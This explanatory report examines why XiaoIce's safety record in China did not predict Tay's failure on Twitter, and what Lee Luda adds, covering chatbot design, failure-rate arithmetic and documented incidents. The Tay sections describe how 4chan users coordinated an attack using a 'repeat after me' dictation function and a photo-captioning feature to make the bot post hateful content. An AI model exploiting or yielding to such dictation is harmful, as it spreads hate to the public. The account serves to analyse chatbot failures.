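# Why XiaoIce's safe record in China did not predict Tay's failure, and what Lee Luda adds

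## What were XiaoIce, Tay and Lee Luda, and what is a safe record?

XiaoIce, Tay and Lee Luda were social chatbots, built for open-ended conversation and company rather than for completing a set task. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 and Tay in the United States on 23 March 2016. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Lee Luda in South Korea on 23 December 2020. XiaoIce attracted many millions of users and ran for years, although it was sometimes removed from Chinese platforms. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after users had made it post racist messages. Scatter Lab suspended Luda about three weeks after launch, amid users' sexual abuse of the chatbot and its hateful replies about minorities.

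When Tay went online, Microsoft had almost two years of experience with XiaoIce. Whether that experience could predict what would happen on Twitter depends on what a good record is evidence of, which depends partly on what causes a chatbot to give a bad reply.

### The three chatbots

*From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a Microsoft survey by Shum, He and Li (2018), starts with Eliza, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. Eliza matched the user's typing against hand-written scripts. The survey distinguishes social chatbots from personal assistants such as Apple's Siri and from systems that complete a task, such as booking a flight. Developers design social chatbots to keep a conversation going and measure them by how well they do it, whereas a booking system does well when the conversation ends quickly.

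Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), who made XiaoIce ("Little Ice"), describe it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* as a companion with which people form long-term emotional bonds. By 2018 they counted over 660 million subscribed users in five countries, on more than 40 platforms, including the Chinese messaging services WeChat and QQ and the microblog Weibo. The figure reported on the day Tay launched was much smaller, at 15 million people in China, via Weibo (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*). For WeChat, the makers chose the persona of an 18-year-old girl after going through the conversations of millions of people, marking as undesirable those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and finding that most of the rest were young women.

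Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay. It imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 write online, and people could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging services GroupMe and Kik. Microsoft disclosed little about how it built Tay. According to Vanian, the company mentioned public data with the names taken out, artificial intelligence, and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

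Lee Luda (some reports write "Iruda") had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and ran on Facebook Messenger. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, The Korea Times) reports more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers. The Korea Times (2021) at first reported that the service stopped on Monday 11 January, but Lee's article gives the 12th.

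### How a social chatbot chose its replies

A social chatbot of that period could look up an answer, compose one, or fall back on a line a person had written in advance.

To look up an answer, which is called retrieval, the program searches a large store of past exchanges for a message that resembles the user's and sends the reply that followed it. To compose an answer, the program uses a neural network that has learned from many such exchanges. The network generates a new sentence word by word, predicting which word is likely to come next. Hand-written rules apply to both methods. When a listed word appears, a typical rule blocks the reply or sends a fixed line that changes the subject.

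XiaoIce combined these methods. In the 2018 version that Zhou and colleagues describe, one search returns up to 400 candidate replies from stored exchanges, the network generates up to 20 more, and a second search adds up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles. A ranking model scores how well each candidate fits the user's message, the conversation so far and the persona. The program then picks at random from the candidates above a set score. If no candidate is valid, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce sends a line from its editors, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

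Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce retrieved 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations, of which it had more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Its makers had three judges rate replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to delight the user). The network alone scored 0 on 66.6 percent of its replies, retrieval alone on 35.0 percent, and the two together on 23.1 percent. It is less clear how much of this system already existed in early 2016, when Tay's makers could have learned from it.

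*이루다Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of seminar slides from Hanyang University, traces an early version of Luda to XiaoIce's design. A later version reduced the process to two steps, retrieving replies and ranking them. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people on KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company then filled a database with 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda selected its replies.

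Yoon considers control the great advantage of retrieval, because a company can delete a bad sentence from the store and the bot will not send it again. This works, but only for sentences that somebody has found, and no staff can read 100 million of them. Scatter Lab also used keyword rules, but hateful sentences often contain no forbidden word. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that the company later conceded that filtering out certain terms could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

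Today's language models are built differently. One large network writes every reply, and there is no store of finished answers to clean. Scatter Lab made this change in 2022 with Luda 2.0, when a network with 2.3 billion parameters replaced a reply selector with 130 million, by Yoon's figures. Yoon lists weaker control as the drawback. The same year, Meta released a public demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on a large language model, and Meyer (2022) reported that it was repeating antisemitic tropes almost immediately. The replies of such models still depend on what users say to them, which varies from user to user.

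### Three routes to a bad reply

An offensive sentence on a chatbot's account can have got there in quite different ways.

The user may have dictated the bot's words. If a bot repeats phrases on request, anyone can make it post anything, even if its training has no flaw. Dictation was part of what happened to Tay. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that first parroted its users and later generated racially and politically charged posts of its own.

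Or the bot may have learned it from recent users. People's messages go into the store or the training data while the service is running, so the bot can repeat what one person typed in the morning to someone else in the afternoon. Microsoft promised that Tay would improve with conversation, which suggests that it could learn this way but doesn't show how much. XiaoIce relied heavily on its own past conversations, so it could also learn from recent users, at least in principle. Its makers filtered the store for inappropriate content and for fit with the persona, but if a user drew out a bad reply and the filters missed it, the exchange could serve as a model for later ones.

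The sentence may also have been in the original data before the first user arrived. Luda is the natural example, because its replies came from other people's private chats. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports the company's account that Luda's database held individual sentences, while the model had learned only patterns of conversation. If so, a hateful answer from Luda was most likely something a real person had once written to a partner or friend, which the program repeated in a new context.

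Dictation, learning from recent users and bad original data need different remedies. An operator can stop dictation by removing the function or checking the output, and can stop learning from recent users by vetting their messages or switching the learning off. Bad original data needs cleaning. The source of a sentence matters at least as much for judging how far a past record can be relied on. Dictated and recently learned sentences come from the current users, so they change when the users do. The original data stays the same, but different questions retrieve different parts of it, so an offensive sentence can remain there for years without anyone typing the message that retrieves it.

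### What a safe record is evidence of

In this report, a user population is the people who use a chatbot in one place and period, with their habits, language, rules and aims. XiaoIce's users on Weibo in 2015 are one population, and Tay's on Twitter in March 2016 are another. A failure is an output or event serious enough that the operator, the platform or the public treats it as unacceptable. Failure therefore depends partly on who is judging. If a Chinese platform removes XiaoIce, that counts as a failure, even if a reader elsewhere would see nothing wrong with the bot. A safe record is a period of use in which few or no serious failures became known. Such a period may still include serious failures, because a chatbot can go badly wrong in a private conversation that nobody reports.

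A hostile user is someone who tries to make a chatbot produce harmful or embarrassing output, or who abuses it for the sake of abuse. The threat to a chatbot is what hostile users want to do to it, can do and have the opportunity to do. The same program can therefore face a mild threat in one setting and a severe one in another.

People who cite a chatbot's good record may mean that users like it, that ordinary use seldom goes wrong, or that it withstands attack. Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for the others.

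XiaoIce's published figures mostly measure how much people liked it. Its makers judged success by the number of active users and the average number of conversation turns per session, which was 23, and used the same measures to decide whether a new component was an improvement. Neither measures safety, since someone who spends fifty turns trying to trick the bot into an obscenity raises the average as much as a lonely person who talks for fifty turns. The judges' ratings also measured how engaging replies were, with a 0 for any reply that shut down the conversation.

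Luda's second version is a good example of a safe record in ordinary use. In the Asia Economy article *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, Lee reports that Scatter Lab took a random sample of its replies before the October 2022 launch and found 99.56 percent of them safe, against a target of 99 percent. This is good evidence of what a typical user would see, though it still means about one unsafe reply in 230, or 4,400 in every million. A random sample includes each kind of conversation in proportion to how often it occurs, so if few people in the sample were attacking the bot, the result provides almost no evidence of how it responds to attacks. Scatter Lab seems to have understood this, because it also introduced a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties for abusive users.

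A little arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Let $h$ be the share of a bot's replies that go to hostile users, $a$ the failure rate in ordinary use and $b$ the failure rate under attack. The overall failure rate is then

$$r = (1-h)\,a + h\,b.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 0.1 percent and $b$ is 50 percent, so that every second hostile attempt succeeds. In a population where one reply in a thousand goes to a hostile user, $r$ is about 0.15 percent, and the bot would pass Scatter Lab's target easily. Where one reply in five does, $r$ is about 10 percent. The program is identical in both cases. Nor could the operator have read the danger off the first figure: with $b$ at 5 percent instead of 50, $r$ would have been about 0.105 percent, and it would take tens of thousands of checked replies to tell the two apart. (The formula also treats $b$ as fixed, which is generous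 to the bot if its attackers learn as they go.)

A safe record is evidence that a chatbot withstands attack only if people have attacked it and failed, with about the skill, persistence and opportunity that the next hostile users will have. A period without incidents could mean either that the bot is robust or that no one seriously attacked it, and neither the number of users nor the length of the period is enough to tell which. Records do not usually include the number of failed attacks.

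The basic facts of the three launches are as follows.

| Chatbot | Maker | Launch | Country and first platforms | Persona | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | Microsoft | May 2014 | China; WeChat, Weibo and others | Girl of 18 (on WeChat) | Years of service; spun off into a separate company in July 2020 |
| Tay | Microsoft Research and Bing | 23 March 2016 | United States; Twitter, GroupMe, Kik | American aged 18 to 24 | Withdrawal after about 16 hours |
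| Lee Luda | Scatter Lab | 23 December 2020 | South Korea; Facebook Messenger | Female student of 20 | Suspension on 11 or 12 January 2021; version 2.0 in October 2022 |

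## How safe was XiaoIce's record in China?

XiaoIce already had a blemished record when Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016. In 2014 Tencent removed XiaoIce from its app WeChat within days of the bot's launch and published screenshots of lewd replies. When XiaoIce reappeared on Weibo, its public comments drew complaints there too. Tencent removed it again in 2017 and 2019. Those later removals are evidence of how well the bot's filters worked over the years, but not of what Microsoft could have known when it launched Tay.

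### Three days on WeChat

Microsoft released XiaoIce on WeChat on Thursday 29 May 2014 as a public test. The company registered 100,000 accounts, all with the same picture and the bot's Chinese name, Xiaobing, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. People could talk to an account alone or add it to a group chat. Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce joined 1.5 million groups within 72 hours. On Sunday 1 June WeChat deleted almost all the accounts.

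Sources disagree about how long XiaoIce lasted, but it was in service for three days before WeChat blocked it. Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo*, from the summer of 2014, gives six days. That number probably comes from press reports like Gao (2014), *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*, published in China Daily on 3 June. Gao called the bot six days old and wrote that WeChat had blocked it for a second day on Monday. Counting the launch day, XiaoIce was in its sixth day on 3 June, but WeChat had blocked it since Sunday.

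Tencent said it acted after many users asked whether their chats might leak, according to Global Times' *Microsoft, Tencent in chatbot spat* (2014). Tencent also complained of junk accounts registered in bulk and of bots that imitated users' actions. The screenshots of "lewd language" appear in a later South China Morning Post article about the case. Microsoft denied the charges, blamed the bad publicity on fake copies of XiaoIce and paid commenters, and called the removal the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl".

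Tencent may well have had a commercial motive, but its complaints could still be true. Two analysts told Global Times that it was protecting its platform, and Microsoft did hope to bring its search engine Bing to Chinese phones through WeChat. Still, a platform could fairly describe 100,000 identical accounts as bulk registration. As for the lewd replies, the developers admitted to Gao that XiaoIce could be too talkative and cynical, because it had learned from some 15 million snippets of online dialogue in which explicit talk about sex was common. This was bad original data, as the previous section uses the term, and it caused trouble within three days.

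The privacy complaint is harder to judge because Microsoft's accounts conflict. In June the company said that its servers stored customer information temporarily and safely. In September the product manager, Li Di, said that XiaoIce wiped dialogues immediately "without any recording" (Wang, 2014, *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing*). Yet Zhou and colleagues, including Li, write that the team started collecting users' conversations with the bot after the May 2014 launch. Users had good reason to ask what happened to their chats, though the conflicting accounts don't show that any leaked.

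### Complaints and insults on Weibo

About a month after the removal, XiaoIce returned on Weibo, where anyone could read its replies. It gained more than 400,000 followers in about two days and soon caused trouble. When someone asked it a leading question about Ma Huateng, Tencent's founder, it answered "Grass Mud Horse", a well-known Chinese pun on an obscenity, Global Voices reports. Microsoft was quarrelling with Tencent at the time.

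XiaoIce also left unsolicited comments under popular posts. Microsoft responded within about a day with three rules: the bot would talk only to friends or followers, reply only where a user had tagged it, and not greatly outdo people in speed or skill. The rules did little good because people kept tagging it. Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the technology company 360, protested that XiaoIce was filling Weibo's comments with flirting, nonsense and swearing. XiaoIce wrote about a third of the more than 64,000 comments on his post.

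So almost two years before Tay, Microsoft had seen what happens when a bot replies in public to anyone who calls on it. The harm was small, and many readers were amused. But it was a warning about volume and about how easily people could provoke a public reply, and Microsoft would face quite similar problems on Twitter.

People were also abusing the bot itself. In late July 2014, Liu Jun, a journalist at the newspaper Southern Weekly, interviewed XiaoIce on Weibo and asked why it didn't get angry when so many people mocked and insulted it. The bot replied, "You should ask my father." One interview question is weak evidence of how common the abuse was, but Liu evidently expected readers to recognize it. Liu asked only about people insulting the bot, which is easier than making it insult someone else.

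### What Microsoft counted and praised

The interview opens *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot*, which Nautilus published on 28 January 2016, less than two months before Tay's release. Its author, Yongdong Wang, led the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, and the article is probably the best public view of what the company thought it had achieved by then. Wang uses the interview to show how human the bot seemed. He mentions the WeChat launch but not the removal three days later.

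Wang reports more than 10 billion conversations, most of them about private matters, with a peak close to midnight, when people can feel most alone. The average session already lasted 23 turns, against 1.5 to 2.5 for an ordinary digital assistant. He writes that XiaoIce could also become impatient or lose its temper, and he counts this unpredictability among the bot's strengths, since people are unpredictable too. His Nautilus article doesn't give the rate of offensive replies or the number of abusive users, and nothing in it suggests that anybody had systematically tried to make the bot misbehave.

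Wang also wrote that by January 2016, 26 percent of the data in XiaoIce's core chat software came from its own conversations with people. He said the bot had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and was only going to get better, but he didn't mention that users might teach it something bad. The 70 percent that Zhou and colleagues give for 2018 measures replies drawn from the store rather than the store's contents, but the two figures suggest that XiaoIce was growing more dependent on what users had said.

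The user numbers that circulated in early 2016 conflict. Two weeks before Tay's launch, *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (Vanian, 2016) reported that XiaoIce was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, who wrote on the company's blog that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce. A news report that survives on us-patent.info as *Why people in China love Microsoft's Xiaoice virtual companion* counts 40 million smartphone owners in China and Japan together, and the marketing blog Sampi put the Weibo followers at only 2.6 million.

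Zhou and colleagues list 20 million active users for August 2015 and 150 million for August 2016, but by "active" they mean subscribed, so these figures do not settle how many people were using XiaoIce. It is safe to say that tens of millions had signed up by March 2016 and that fewer were talking to the bot. Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* reported that XiaoIce had up to 23 conversations per second, apparently misreading CPS, Microsoft's abbreviation for conversation turns per session.

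A third figure, 6 million, matters more for safety because it concerns what the public could see. Yongdong Wang wrote that six million people had posted their conversations with XiaoIce on social media. The technical paper instead counts 6 million conversation sessions, out of more than 10 billion conversations up to August 2015. If a "conversation" means a whole session, users published about one in 1,700. If it means a single turn, and sessions averaged at most 19 turns, they published about 1 percent at most. Either way, nearly everything XiaoIce wrote stayed private. Users chose what to share, and people probably share a charming or ridiculous exchange more readily than one in which they behaved badly.

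### How the design shaped the record

Most of what outsiders know about XiaoIce's safeguards comes from the paper by Zhou and colleagues, which describes the system as it was in 2018. Besides the filtered store and the editors' lines, they mention that the bot was allowed to decline inappropriate topics. These safeguards may not all have been in place when Microsoft was preparing Tay.

According to the paper's chronology, the version in service in March 2016 was the third generation, launched in August 2015. The network that composes new sentences came with the fifth generation, in August 2017, so the XiaoIce that Tay's makers knew seems to have relied on looking up stored replies, which limits what a hostile user can get a bot to say on any given day. The filter that compares stored replies with the persona uses a component from July 2018, so it can't have existed in that form in March 2016.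 The paper gives no date for when the team began to remove inappropriate content, but the lewd replies of 2014 suggest that the first version had little protection of this kind or that the protection worked badly.

The persona also helped make the bot agreeable, and basing it on "desired" users was a sensible way to find a pleasant manner of speaking. But the people its makers left out could still talk to XiaoIce as much as they liked. Most of the "desired" users were also young women, whereas 75 percent of XiaoIce's users in China were men, according to Li Di in Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, a profile published after the bot separated from Microsoft in 2020.

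XiaoIce's team measured success by turns per session, and the average rose from 5 in the first generation to 7 in July 2014 and 19 in August 2015. Zhou and colleagues print one conversation of more than thirty turns in which the user calls XiaoIce stupid, shameless and a liar, and later confesses to falling in love with it. They present this as an example of how the bot wins a user's trust, and for that user they may be right. But a team that follows this measure learns to build a bot that answers insults with jokes to keep the person talking. This is useful with a teasing user, but it gives someone who is looking for a sentence to screenshot another chance with each further turn.

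### Filters and removals after Tay

In November 2016 CNN and the website China Digital Times reported that XiaoIce dodged questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese state. Su Yutong, a dissident living in Germany, had tried several banned topics and posted the answers on Twitter, according to the CNN report carried by Gant News (2016). *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reported that Microsoft then confirmed "filtering on a range of topics" but did not name them. The bot evaded questions about the Tiananmen massacre and about "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname for President Xi Jinping, so the filter covered at least some of the code words that people used to get around censors. When asked about toppling the Communist Party, it replied that the user would only take a screenshot of its answer. XiaoIce also blacklisted users who kept pressing such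 topics, according to TechStory (2016).

The confirmation doesn't establish when the filtering began. In 2014, the Global Voices writer asked XiaoIce to name recent Chinese leaders or the country's Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and the bot answered that it had no idea. That answer could have come from an early topic filter, or it could have been the bot's usual reply to questions it couldn't handle. Either way, a filter for politics isn't evidence of a filter for racism, and nearly all the published examples are political.

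The political filter also sometimes failed. In August 2017, eight months after Microsoft's confirmation, Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ, along with BabyQ, a bot from the Beijing company Turing Robot. Fortune (2017), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that XiaoIce said its "China dream is to go to America", a twist on one of Xi's slogans. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* attributes nearly the same answer to BabyQ. Most accounts name XiaoIce, but they are not all independent. Several of the sixteen press reports listed in the AI Incident Database's *Chinese Chatbots Question Communist Party* repeat the Financial Times or Reuters, and the Financial Times relied on a screenshot from Weibo.

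If the attribution is right, XiaoIce had a filter for this kind of question and a user got past it. When reporters later tried the bot, its answers were evasive again. When asked about patriotism, it said it was having its period and wanted to rest, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Reason's *Two Chatbots Disappear From China's Biggest App Store After Committing Thought Crimes*. XiaoIce also remained available on WeChat, where it answered a similar question from Business Insider with a string of symbols. A tester who saw only these later replies would have concluded that the filter worked.

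Tencent banned XiaoIce from WeChat in 2019. The South China Morning Post reports that Tencent cited a regulation for public accounts but did not explain what the bot had done. Users suspected the reason was political. The ban counts as a failure, but nobody outside the companies can say what kind. XiaoIce was back on WeChat by August 2021, when Chen (2021) described people using it there to build virtual girlfriends and boyfriends.

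Li Di said that the developers' main response to these scandals was "an enormous filter system", which kept the bot away from sex and politics and made it "dumber". Sixth Tone found users who complained bitterly that the change had spoiled their relationship with it. XiaoIce's makers had to give up some of what users liked to make it safer, and part of its later good behaviour resulted from its earlier failures. The later filters and growth in users do not show how safe XiaoIce was in 2016.

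### How much attack the record contained

In the most direct test of XiaoIce against Tay's kind of attack, just after Tay's withdrawal, Charlie Custer, an editor at the news site Tech in Asia, sent XiaoIce on WeChat some of the things people had said to Tay. *Microsoft’s WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn’t racist like Tay* (McEleny, 2016) reports that XiaoIce proved more resilient and nearly concluded that Custer was a bad person. McEleny suggests that the 2014 ban may have helped, since Microsoft worked with WeChat to make the bot safer before its return.

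This is real evidence that XiaoIce did not simply repeat whatever a user fed it, and it makes an explanation of Tay's failure purely by its users less convincing. But Custer was one person, using prompts that had worked on a different bot in a different language, and Microsoft had just had every reason to check XiaoIce's defences. A few failed attempts also leave a lot of room for weakness. Suppose a bot gives way to one hostile message in twenty. The chance that it withstands twenty such messages in a row is

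$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

if the attempts are independent, so a tester would quite often come away thinking that it was safe.

The strongest point in XiaoIce's favour before Tay is that it had learned from its users for well over a year without any publicly known slide into hatred. If ordinary conversation with tens of millions of people were enough to ruin a bot of this type, somebody would probably have noticed. The many insults it received had not ruined it either. But Microsoft couldn't learn from this record what happens when users set out to teach a bot hateful material, because there is no sign that any sizeable group had tried this with XiaoIce. When people did provoke it, as with the question about Tencent's founder, it sometimes gave them what they wanted.

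Microsoft could have learned more than outsiders because it held the conversation logs. Its staff had labelled the chats of millions of people to choose XiaoIce's persona. Those chats seem to have been between humans, but applying the same labels to XiaoIce's own logs would have given a rough value for $h$, the share of replies that went to hostile users. A sample of the bot's replies to those users would have given an estimate of $b$, the failure rate under attack. Zhou and colleagues publish neither number.

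## What did Microsoft take from XiaoIce, and how did Tay fail?

XiaoIce led Microsoft to hope that Americans would enjoy a similar chatbot. Many writers have inferred that the company also took XiaoIce's years in China as a sign that Tay would be safe, but no public document shows this. Tay's worst posts came largely from a simple function that made it post whatever a user typed. People still dispute whether Tay also learned hatred from its users.

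### What Microsoft wrote about XiaoIce

The main document is *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published on the company's blog on 25 March, two days after the launch. Lee apologized and wrote that the "great experience" with XiaoIce in China had made Microsoft wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a "radically different cultural environment", and that Tay was its first attempt to find out.

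This claim is about appeal. A captivating bot amuses people and keeps them talking, which is what XiaoIce's makers had been measuring. Lee did not write that XiaoIce had been safe, or that Microsoft had expected Tay to be safe because of it. His phrase "radically different" is even a reason to doubt that experience with users in China would apply to the new users. But he wrote it after the failure, when the difference was easy to see.

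The commercial case for Tay also rested on the appeal of bots. In *Clippy's Back*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, Bass (2016) reports that Qi Lu, who oversaw Microsoft's applications and services, became serious about bots during a visit to China, where he saw people book hotels and buy cinema tickets by texting in WeChat. About 20,000 Chinese companies were already using XiaoIce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made conversation with computers his first big new strategy and was due to present it to 5,000 software developers on 30 March, a week after Tay's launch.

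The stronger claim, that XiaoIce's record reassured Microsoft about abuse, comes mostly from journalists. Motherboard read Lee's post as an attempt to explain that Microsoft had missed the danger of Twitter because its Chinese bot had never met this kind of abuse. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* added that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and "never saw anything like this". Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*, a much later retelling, presents the plan for an American bot as a direct result of confidence from XiaoIce's success. These are reasonable guesses about what people at Microsoft were thinking, but Lee's post doesn't contain the argument that Motherboard found in it. XiaoIce had also given lewd replies and used obscenities when provoked.

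### Did Microsoft rely on XiaoIce for safety?

The precautions listed in Lee's post are the best evidence against the idea that Microsoft relied on XiaoIce's record alone to judge Tay safe. He wrote that Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot under various conditions.

Outsiders could see some of Tay's filtering, and it covered American topics. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared replies on sensitive topics such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also had a fixed answer about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Microsoft would not have found these topics by studying XiaoIce's conversations in China, so someone at the company had thought about what Americans might use to provoke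 Tay.

Lili Cheng, who ran the research lab that developed Tay, told Bass before the launch, "Tay is going to offend somebody." In a profile on Microsoft's site, she described her projects of the past twenty years as mostly "social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous". Her lab seems to have treated Tay as an experiment, though its subjects were the general public.

But after the withdrawal, Cheng told Bass that the team had probably been "overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the challenge was social. Eric Horvitz, who managed Microsoft's research in artificial intelligence, went further, telling Vanian (2018) in *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem*, "We didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world." Trust in XiaoIce could explain this gap in the planning, but so could haste or a research lab's lack of practice in releasing products. Neither Cheng nor Horvitz mentioned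 XiaoIce as the reason.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closest to doing so. In *Tools and Weapons*, a 2019 book written with Carol Ann Browne, he treats Tay as XiaoIce launched in America under a new name. According to Gadgets 360, he concluded that Tay's withdrawal had taught Microsoft something about how norms differ between cultures, and had shown that AI needed better safeguards. The lesson about norms suggests that Microsoft had expected Americans to treat the bot much as Chinese users did, though the need for safeguards would apply in any culture.

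Smith's cross-cultural lesson is unclear, however, because his story is partly about a dispute over Tay's name. Lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift had written to him that "Tay" was closely associated with her, and Gizmodo reports that he took this dispute as an example of "differing cultural practices". Smith, a lawyer, was also writing for general readers three years later, so his book is good evidence of how Microsoft's leadership came to tell the story but weaker evidence of what the engineers believed in March 2016.

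Lee's post gives a more ordinary reason for Microsoft's confidence. The company had first tried Tay in a closed test with a limited, chosen group of users. Lee wrote that once the team felt comfortable with how these users were interacting with Tay, it wanted to invite a broader group, and Twitter seemed the logical place to find one. He also described the stress tests as a way to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which sounds more like a test of ordinary use than of attack. Microsoft's mistake was therefore, at least in part, to infer how Tay would fare on Twitter from how it had fared with friendly American testers, and the company could have made that mistake even if XiaoIce had never existed.

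XiaoIce probably made launching Tay seem less risky, since Microsoft already ran a chatbot that tens of millions of people used and liked. But no one is known to have argued that XiaoIce's record showed Tay would be safe.

### How the attack unfolded

Tay posted its first tweet on the morning of Wednesday 23 March. According to New America, it sent more than 96,000 tweets in the next 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, which was too many for any team to read as they appeared.

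Hostile users found Tay within hours. The first thread about it on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, was timestamped 11:00. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum history of the case describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and encouraged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. A blogger with experience in software development later read the threads and matched them with Tay's tweets. He found that people had at first baited the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. Some replies amused them, but he judged that hours of this had little effect on Tay.

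In an exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, one user tried to bait Tay into making an antisemitic remark, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then typed "repeat after me", followed by the remark, and Tay posted it.

According to the blogger's timeline, a Twitter user found this function by accident at about 16:50. At 16:55 somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example to prove they worked. BuzzFeed News reports that word also spread on 8chan, a similar message board, and that other people joined in simply because they had noticed what users could make Tay post.

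Microsoft has never explained how the function worked, but it was probably a hand-written rule that looked for messages beginning with a fixed phrase and sent back whatever came after it. ALICE, a well-known chatbot from the 1990s, had rules of this kind. Such a rule works without interpreting the text, and nothing checks the output unless the programmers also filter it. Tay evidently had some protection against the direct question, but none that worked when a user dictated the same words.

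This changes the arithmetic of an attack. Let $q$ be the share of hostile messages that use the repeat function, $p_1$ the chance that such a message succeeds and $p_0$ the chance that ordinary baiting succeeds. The failure rate under attack, $b$, is then

$$b = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that baiting works once in a hundred attempts and the repeat function works every time. While nobody knows about the function, $q$, the share of hostile messages that use it, is zero, and $b$, the share of hostile messages that succeed, is 1 percent. When half of the hostile messages use the function, $b$ is 50.5 percent, even though Microsoft has not changed the program. A test at midday would have given a fairly reassuring figure that no longer applied by evening.

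Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". That description fits if it refers to coordinated abuse as this report uses the term, meaning hostile use in which people act on each other's findings or calls, with or without a leader. Within five minutes, one person's discovery had become a method that everyone on the board could copy without any skill.

Users also exploited Tay's photo-captioning feature, which circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Bass, who was older than the intended audience, sent a selfie and was told to "hold on to that youth girl!" BuzzFeed News shows that the same feature, given a photograph of Hitler, produced a result Microsoft could not defend. The user supplied only the picture and Tay supplied the caption, so this was strictly neither learning nor dictation. A filter that checks only the text would miss a caption that is harmless on a selfie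 but offensive on another face.

People then shared screenshots of Tay's replies on Twitter and back on 4chan. By Thursday morning Microsoft was deleting many of the worst tweets, but it couldn't delete the screenshots. A screenshot could also leave out the user's "repeat after me" message, making a dictated sentence look like Tay's own opinion.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay announced just past midnight that it needed sleep and stopped posting. If that time and the 4chan timestamps are in the same time zone, Tay stayed online for about seven hours after the instructions appeared. At its average rate, it would have sent about 42,000 tweets in that time. Microsoft failed to foresee the trick and was also slow to notice it or act on it.

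### Did Tay learn hatred or repeat it?

The best-known account is that Twitter taught Tay to be racist. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a scholarly article on how people understood the bot's behaviour, describes Tay as learning from its interactions with users and reports that Microsoft shut it down for its obscene and inflammatory tweets. BBC's *Tay* attributes the bot's views to "nurture, not nature". Walker (2016), writing in Reason the day after the launch, gives the clearest version. He accepts that Tay repeated phrases on command, but adds that it also learned from such remarks and used them in conversations with other people.

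People had good reason to believe that Tay had picked up its opinions from its users. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and Kati London, one of its researchers, had told BuzzFeed News the same before the release. In its first statement after the failure, printed in The Verge, the company began its explanation with the words "As it learns" and said that some inappropriate responses reflected how people were interacting with the bot.

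But Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On Thursday a spokesperson told eWeek about a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Lee wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". A specific vulnerability sounds much more like the repeat function than like gradual learning from abusive users. But Lee did not name the vulnerability, and he also wrote in the post that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", so gradual learning remains a possible explanation.

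People who looked at individual tweets tended to find that users had dictated them. The Verge's reporter searched Tay's timeline and concluded that many of its nastiest posts were copies of what users had told it to repeat. IFLScience wrote early on that Tay had parroted whatever followed the words "repeat after me", rather than reading racist texts and coming to believe them.

The blogger who traced the threads changed his mind, which makes his account especially useful. He first wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse it and mix it with other phrases, so that each new conversation reinforced it. When he looked for examples, he found none, so he withdrew the claim and concluded that Tay had repeated the text only directly after the command. He later added one offensive tweet that no such command had prompted, so he did not end up claiming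 that every offensive tweet was dictated.

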